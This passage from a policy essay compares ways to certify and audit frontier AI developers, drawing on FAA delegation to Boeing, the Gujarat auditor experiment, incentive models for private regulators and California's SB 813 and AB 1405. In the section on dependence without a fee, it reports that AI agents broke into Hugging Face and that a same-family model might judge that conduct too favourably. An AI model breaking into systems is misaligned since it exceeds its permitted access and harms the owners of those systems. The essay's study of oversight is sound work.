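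Individual approval soon proved useful. In November 2021 the *Seattle Times* reported on a letter in which the FAA's oversight office complained that Boeing was putting forward people without the necessary expertise. FAA staff had learned this by interviewing the candidates, and could not have learned it by reviewing Boeing's written procedures. The law was less successful at protecting people in Boeing's ODA unit from pressure. An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against the people in it.

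The FAA has since adjusted how much it delegates to Boeing. It had already taken back the final sign-off on each new 737 MAX in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. That year it renewed Boeing's authorization for three years instead of the five the company had requested. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts, and the FAA limited production. The agency renewed the authorization for another three years in 2025. That September it let Boeing resume the final sign-off for both models in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors handling it in the other weeks.

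Boeing's certifiers acted for the government, so the FAA had an obvious right to choose them. No American agency approves a frontier developer's testers, who act only for the developer. A legislature that offers a benefit for their work could still require the developer to have a few senior assessors approved before receiving it. The Boeing case suggests that the legislature should also protect those assessors from retaliation and let them communicate directly with whoever approved them.

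### Before the work, during it or after harm

An official who had to approve the researcher's appointment would have seen that her application contained no biology, and the developer could have added a biologist in time to prevent the injuries. But an official who reviews an appointment in advance has only papers and perhaps an interview, and may approve someone who interviews well but is bad at testing. Approval also takes time and skilled staff, which a small state agency may not have. After an accident, the developer will point out that the government approved its choice.

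An inspector who visits during an assessment can examine the work itself. With a biologist's help, the inspector could read the researcher's questions, notice the missing subject and ask why she left it out. This is probably the best evidence of competence available before an accident. But inspectors see only a sample of the work, and a developer may finish an assessment and release the model between visits.

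A court that reviews the choice after harm has the fullest record, including internal messages and the test that the assessor failed to run. It also knows the outcome. In an experiment that Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published in 1995, about a quarter of the people asked in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among people told that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, more than half considered the city negligent. Jurors who know that 12 people were poisoned may likewise decide that the researcher was incompetent, even if most specialists would have approved her test at the time.

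Fresh judgment is therefore safest before the work begins, when the reviewer doesn't know the outcome and the developer can still change the team. After harm, reasonable selection is fairer, because the court considers only what the developer knew or could have discovered when it chose. The developer would need a dated record of whom it considered, whom it consulted and why it thought the person it chose could do the job. Courts will also review very few of these choices, because a poor choice of assessor won't reach a judge unless the model hurts someone.

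## Who certifies, who pays and how certification is lost

A legal benefit for certified developers protects the public only if certifiers refuse developers that don't qualify and withdraw certificates from those that stop qualifying. In most of the American proposals, however, the developer chooses and pays its certifier, so a certifier that refuses a developer may lose a customer.

Suppose a certifier makes $2 million a year in profit from one developer, and its business is worth $40 million. This year the developer's testing is too weak to pass. If the certifier refuses the certificate, the developer will go to a more lenient rival, and the certifier will lose the $2 million. If it grants the certificate, it will lose its license, and with it the business, only if something goes wrong and officials blame the certifier. If the chance of that is 2 percent, the expected loss is $0.8 million,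 so the certifier is better off financially granting the certificate. If officials rechecked one certificate in five and closed any certifier they caught, the expected loss would be $8 million, more than the certifier would lose by refusing.

Some certifiers would refuse on principle and would lose customers to less principled rivals. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that SB 813's March 2025 text could start a "race to the bottom" of this kind. The bill's main check on certifiers' independence was weak because each certifier would have audited its own board, resources and funding, then sent the findings to the attorney general.

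Competition between certifiers could produce better and cheaper tests, as supporters of private certification expect, if developers want a certificate to impress customers, who may know which certifiers are strict. But a legal benefit is usually the same whichever certifier issues the certificate, so a developer that mainly wants protection in court has little reason to pay for a strict certifier. The least trustworthy developers may then be the most eager to apply, as with TRUSTe's privacy seals.

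Credit ratings provide some evidence that it matters who pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

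### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues' own evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, although the rules already looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and each four-person team had to renew its certification every two years. An audit firm could examine the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping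 measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The new rules applied to audits for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
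4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At those factories, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. Under the new rules, such false reports fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

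Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution because factories expected a bad result to have consequences. Under California's SB 813, a bad result has no automatic consequence, though a plaintiff or a state official may use it.

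The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. If nobody rechecked the readings, a factory could use a bribe to undermine the effect of higher pay, and rechecking would be less effective if lenient auditors still attracted more customers. A separate, non-randomized comparison suggests that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year improved reporting further.

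The Gujarat results are encouraging for AI, but certifying AI developers differs in two ways. First, an engineer can repeat a smoke measurement, and a second evaluator can rerun a test of whether a model writes working malware, but nobody can recheck a judgment that a model's yearly risk of disaster is below one in ten million. Second, Gujarat's audits were compulsory, whereas a developer in an opt-in scheme could leave if it disliked its assigned auditor.

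### Bounties and vigilance

Governments could also pay certifiers for being strict, but the obvious way to do this may fail. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) takes Han and colleagues' model of a race between AI companies and adds the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

Each private regulator first decides whether to be strict or lax. Being strict means paying for good tests and staff. Companies see the regulator's choice and then decide whether to take precautions. Some always do, some never do, and some do only when their regulator is strict. If a strict regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows the company down.

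The government can pay regulators in one of two ways. A "bounty" incentive pays only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" incentive pays by default, but the government takes the money back if a regulator misses unsafe behavior. In the main example, being strict costs a regulator 1 extra unit, and the government pays 1.2. A strict regulator has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax one catches none. The table gives the regulator's average profit.

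| How companies behave | Bounty, strict | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, strict | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is strict | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because there a strict regulator changes what companies do. Under the bounty, a strict regulator deters everyone, so it catches nobody and loses 1. It does better by becoming lax, and companies then stop taking precautions. Under the vigilant incentive, the strict regulator keeps its payment and makes 0.2, while the lax one loses its payment for missing unsafe companies. The incentive works here as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being strict.

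The first row shows why the vigilant incentive doesn't always work. If companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a lax regulator has no unsafe behavior to miss and earns 1.2, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe behavior can return. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. At the intermediate levels of risk where the race needs intervention, many regulators became strict, but some did not.

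A larger payment would make more regulators strict, but in the model it would also slow some companies whose risks society should accept. That concern is smaller when the model includes harm to outsiders. If this harm equals 20 percent of the benefit of getting new AI capabilities early, private regulators improve welfare much more than they do when the harm is left out.

The model makes some demanding assumptions. The government must be able to find unsafe behavior that private regulators missed, or it can't take the money back. The model also assumes that companies can't avoid regulation and can't bribe or befriend their regulators. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model collusion, and that regulators might not want a business in which one failure to detect unsafe behavior could ruin them. The model also leaves out the fees companies pay, though Bova and colleagues expect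 companies to pay more to regulators they think will be lenient.

Bova and colleagues also compare private regulators with a government that regulates companies directly and is equally good at catching unsafe behavior. The government deters more of this behavior because it never becomes lax, but it also keeps slowing companies when the risk is low. They prefer private regulators because governments don't know how high the risk is. This conclusion depends on the government always being strict, but OSHA's practice of keeping workplaces in its program after fatal accidents suggests that official examiners can become lax too.

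None of the American bills described earlier adopts the vigilant incentive, but some include a similar penalty for certifiers. Under SB 813's March 2025 text, the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Whether a certifier kept its business could therefore have depended on luck rather than on how carefully it worked. Connecticut's rule is closer to the vigilant incentive because the harm must also reflect a material flaw in the IVO's program.

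### California's rules on fees and staff

The signed version of SB 813 lets the company being assessed pay the IVO. In GovBuddy's copy of the text, the IVO may charge "reasonable market rates" but may not accept terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. The company may not control the IVO, and the IVO must have "no operational or management dependence" on the company. Each year the IVO must tell the state about any funding change that could affect its independence.

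The fee rule prevents crude deals such as a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, which is the threat that mattered in the $2 million example. The market rate is also a poor safeguard if the market rewards shallow work, as in Gujarat, where the going rate was too low to pay for a proper audit. California's agency could use the word "reasonable" to question suspiciously cheap audits as well as expensive ones.

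The companion law, AB 1405, applies to anyone who sells covered AI audits, whether or not the state has designated them as IVOs. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency will run a public registry of auditors, charge them annual fees and let people report misconduct. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. If the agency confirms a violation, it may remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The statute's deadline for the registry is January 1, 2029, but the governor's September order moved it into 2027.

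An auditor may not accept an audit if a financial, employment or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not evaluate its own earlier work. According to Mondaq, it may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Someone who ran a developer's cybersecurity tests until March therefore couldn't join an audit firm and audit those tests in September.

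The law is less strict about auditors who go to work for the companies they audit. The 2025 version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The enacted law bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore finish a favorable report and apply to the developer a few days later. The hope of a well-paid job can influence an auditor long before any negotiation starts, though legislators may have worried that a longer ban would discourage people from entering a small profession.

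Licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions are exempt from some reporting and independence rules. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it must notify the state accountancy board, which then investigates. These accountants and firms already answer to a professional regulator, though it may know little about AI.

The registry won't recheck a sample of audits as the engineers did in Gujarat. The agency may investigate alleged violations, but someone has to notice a problem first. Investigators would have records to examine, because the law requires auditors to explain their scope, results and limitations and to keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.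 Random checks would add to that cost, since the state would need people able to repeat the technical work.

### Government tests first, private verifiers later

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give the government a much larger role. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes mandatory federal standards for developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would do all the examinations at first, because ARI thinks a healthy market of independent verification organizations (IVOs) doesn't yet exist.

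If one developed, the government could share the work in two further phases. In phase two, the developer would choose an IVO for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the government would also examine the developer. In phase three, the developer would choose one IVO for each type of risk and the government would assign another. ARI would allow each new phase only if officials certified that enough capable IVOs existed.

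Even then, IVOs would check only whether developers followed their safety frameworks. The government would decide whether the frameworks were good enough and would impose any penalty. It would also keep doing some examinations itself, partly so that its staff could recognize poor work by an IVO.

Developers' fees would go through a government-run fund. ARI would limit the share of an IVO's income that could come from any one developer, require IVOs to rotate, and restrict staff moves between examiners and developers. The income limit would be hard to set in a small market. If only five developers were covered, an IVO that worked equally for all of them would still get 20 percent of its income from each.

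The table compares these rules with those of the Gujarat experiment.

| | California's laws | ARI's third phase | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | The developer | The developer chooses one and the government assigns one | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The developer, directly | The developer, through a government fund | A central fund |
| Who rechecks the work? | The agency, if it investigates | The government, which also compares the two examinations | Independent engineers, for 20 percent of readings |
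| What does an inaccurate examiner risk? | Its designation or registration | Its accreditation, if it acted in bad faith | Lower pay in the second year |

The paired examinations are ARI's best protection against leniency, because any marked difference between them would lead to a review. But an IVO that the government assigned to one developer might still avoid seeming severe, because it might want other developers to choose it later. The Gujarat results are reassuring, since audit firms reported more truthfully under the new rules even while selling audits to other factories under the old ones.

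ARI's blueprint is not opt-in. An examination would never give the developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability, so developers couldn't use a lenient IVO to defeat an injured person's claim. Developers would still want a favorable report to avoid government penalties. ARI would give IVOs some protection from lawsuits, but only while the government was examining the same risks. The FRONTIER Act would protect them even when the public depended on their work.

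Government examiners don't have to please a customer, but they may still be lenient or understaffed. ARI thinks the government can maintain the expertise but probably can't examine every developer and every risk continuously as the industry grows. There are few frontier developers for now, so the workload is manageable, which is an argument for starting with government examiners.

### The software industry's objection

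The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 in a letter to Senator McNerney two weeks before the bill became law. It argued that California was choosing auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what an audit should examine. Testing methods are still developing and depend on the system and the risk, so a state designation could favor some methods too early. BSA wanted California to rely on national and international standards and accreditation.

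BSA also complained that the bill set few minimum qualifications for IVOs. An applicant doesn't have to show a minimum amount of experience, similar past work, accreditation, or independent validation of its methods. The criticism is fair, but it fits poorly with the claim that the field is too young, because detailed qualifications in the statute would have been more likely to favor particular methods too early. Leaving the criteria to an agency that must review them regularly is a reasonable compromise, provided the agency sets demanding ones.

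BSA's other main concern in the letter was that a voluntary audit might become compulsory in practice. Courts may hear that a defendant had an audit, so companies might buy one for fear of how a jury would view its absence. BSA asked legislators to state that neither the lack of an audit nor a decision not to hire an IVO could by itself establish fault. The enacted law states only that it doesn't create liability solely for failing to comply with a standard, and that nobody needs an audit to develop or use AI in California. A plaintiff could still question a company's lack of an audit.

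As an alternative, BSA recommended risk management programs and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. These could improve safety and would cost less than outside audits, but they wouldn't reveal whether a company was judging its own work too generously.

### Dependence without a fee

An investigator can depend on the company it investigates even if it charges no fee. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a California State Senate news item on McNerney's website, METR used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. METR also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

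This doesn't show that the credits influenced METR's findings. But few nonprofits could easily spend $400,000 on one investigation, and a company that supplies the credits can refuse them next time. The choice of model creates a separate risk, because a model that helps read the attackers' records may miss the same things the attackers did or judge their behavior too favorably. An investigator could reduce that risk by having people, or another company's model, check a sample of the work.

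A gift of credits with no conditions attached wouldn't violate SB 813's ban on result-based fees, but it might violate the ban on operational dependence if the IVO couldn't do its work without the developer's help. Reading that second ban too strictly would disqualify every IVO, because any outside tester needs access to the developer's models. The agency could distinguish access, which only the developer can give, from computing power and money, which could come from a common fund. The same question will arise if California pursues the governor's idea of stationing IVOs inside frontier companies.

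### How certification ends

A developer can lose its certificate, or its certifier can lose the authority to issue certificates. Different people usually make these decisions.

| Text | What ends | Who decides | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A model's certificate | The certifier | The model doesn't meet the certifier's requirements |
| SB 813, March 2025 | A certifier's designation | The attorney general | A misleading plan, systematic failure to follow it, lost independence, obsolete methods, or significant harm from a certified model |
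| SB 813, enacted | An IVO's designation | The Government Operations Agency | To be set by the agency, which must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and other failures |
| AB 1405 | An auditor's registration | The same agency | A violation of the act |

Under the enacted SB 813, a developer can be audited but not certified, so it has no certificate to lose. The state can act only against the auditor.

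Three advocacy groups thought the bill's March 2025 grounds for removing a certifier were too narrow. The attorney general couldn't act if a plan was misleading but not "materially" so, if failures to follow the plan were only occasional, or if repeated harm wasn't "significant". The California Senate Judiciary Committee added that the bill didn't explain how the attorney general would monitor certifiers, apart from reading their annual reports and self-audits.

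Officials may also hesitate to remove a certifier because doing so would hurt its innocent clients, as in Ball's hypothetical case. A legislature could give clients that had met their obligations a few months to find a new certifier, but immediately end protection for any developer that had helped deceive the old one.

The enacted SB 813 doesn't specify how much notice an IVO must get before losing its designation, or whether it can have a hearing. The agency has to write those procedures. Government bodies generally must give people notice and a chance to respond before taking away a license they depend on. It's less clear whether this duty would bind a private certifier that withdrew a developer's certificate, so the developer's rights might depend on its contract with the certifier.

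Advance notice protects a developer from a mistaken or malicious decision, but people can get hurt during the notice period. One solution is to suspend the certificate immediately in urgent cases and hold the hearing soon afterward. ARI proposes something similar for emergency orders to stop dangerous AI work. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

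Customers need notice too. A hospital that chose a coding agent partly because of its certificate can't take extra care if nobody tells it that the certificate has been lost. SB 813 doesn't require an IVO that loses its designation to tell its former clients or their customers.

### A developer decertified a month after an accident

Suppose the coding agent deletes the first hospital's records on June 1, while its certificate is valid. The certifier investigates, learns that the developer skipped the crucial test, and withdraws the certificate on July 1. On July 15 the agent, which is still on sale, deletes the records of a second hospital that hadn't heard about the withdrawal. Both hospitals sue for negligence. The table shows the developer's protection under each rule, assuming in the last row that a qualifying audit took place before June.

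| Rule | June 1 accident | July 15 accident |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defense | None |
| SB 813, April 2025 | Presumption of care, which the hospital can rebut | None |
| Ohio H.B. 628 | Strong presumption against liability | None |
| Ball's proposal with retroactive liability | None, if the accident caused the decertification | None |
| SB 813, enacted | The audit is relevant evidence | The audit is relevant evidence |

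Under both 2025 versions of SB 813, a developer's protection depends on whether it was certified on the date of the injury. Decertification in July therefore doesn't restore the first hospital's claim under the March text, even though the certifier now knows that the developer was careless. Under the April text, the hospital can use the certifier's findings to rebut the presumption if it can present them in admissible form. Under the Ohio bill, decertification alone would not defeat the presumption, so the hospital would still have to prove one of the faults the bill lists.

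California's enacted clause has no expiry date, so the developer can mention the audit even if a test was skipped or the auditor has since lost its designation. A jury would probably give the audit little weight after hearing about either problem.

If protection ends only on the date of decertification, developers benefit from delaying it. If the developer could prolong its dispute with the certifier until August 1, the March 2025 defense would cover the July 15 accident as well, and the second hospital would also recover nothing. The developer would therefore have a reason to withhold documents and contest every finding, and a certifier that wanted to keep its client might let it.

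Full retroactive liability would remove that incentive, but it could punish a developer that had done everything its certifier asked. Suppose the certifier had never required the test and withdrew the certificate only because it had tightened its standards after the accident. The developer would lose its protection for failing to meet a requirement that didn't exist in June.

A better rule would end protection on the date the developer stopped meeting the conditions of its certificate, regardless of when the certifier found out. If running the test was a condition, the developer would have had no protection on June 1, and the first hospital could sue. If it wasn't, the developer would keep its protection for that accident and lose it on July 1. Courts would have to decide more disputes about whether developers had met their conditions, so developers would have less certainty than under the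 March 2025 text. But a developer that followed the conditions and kept good records would know it was protected, and a careless developer would gain nothing by delaying the certifier's decision.
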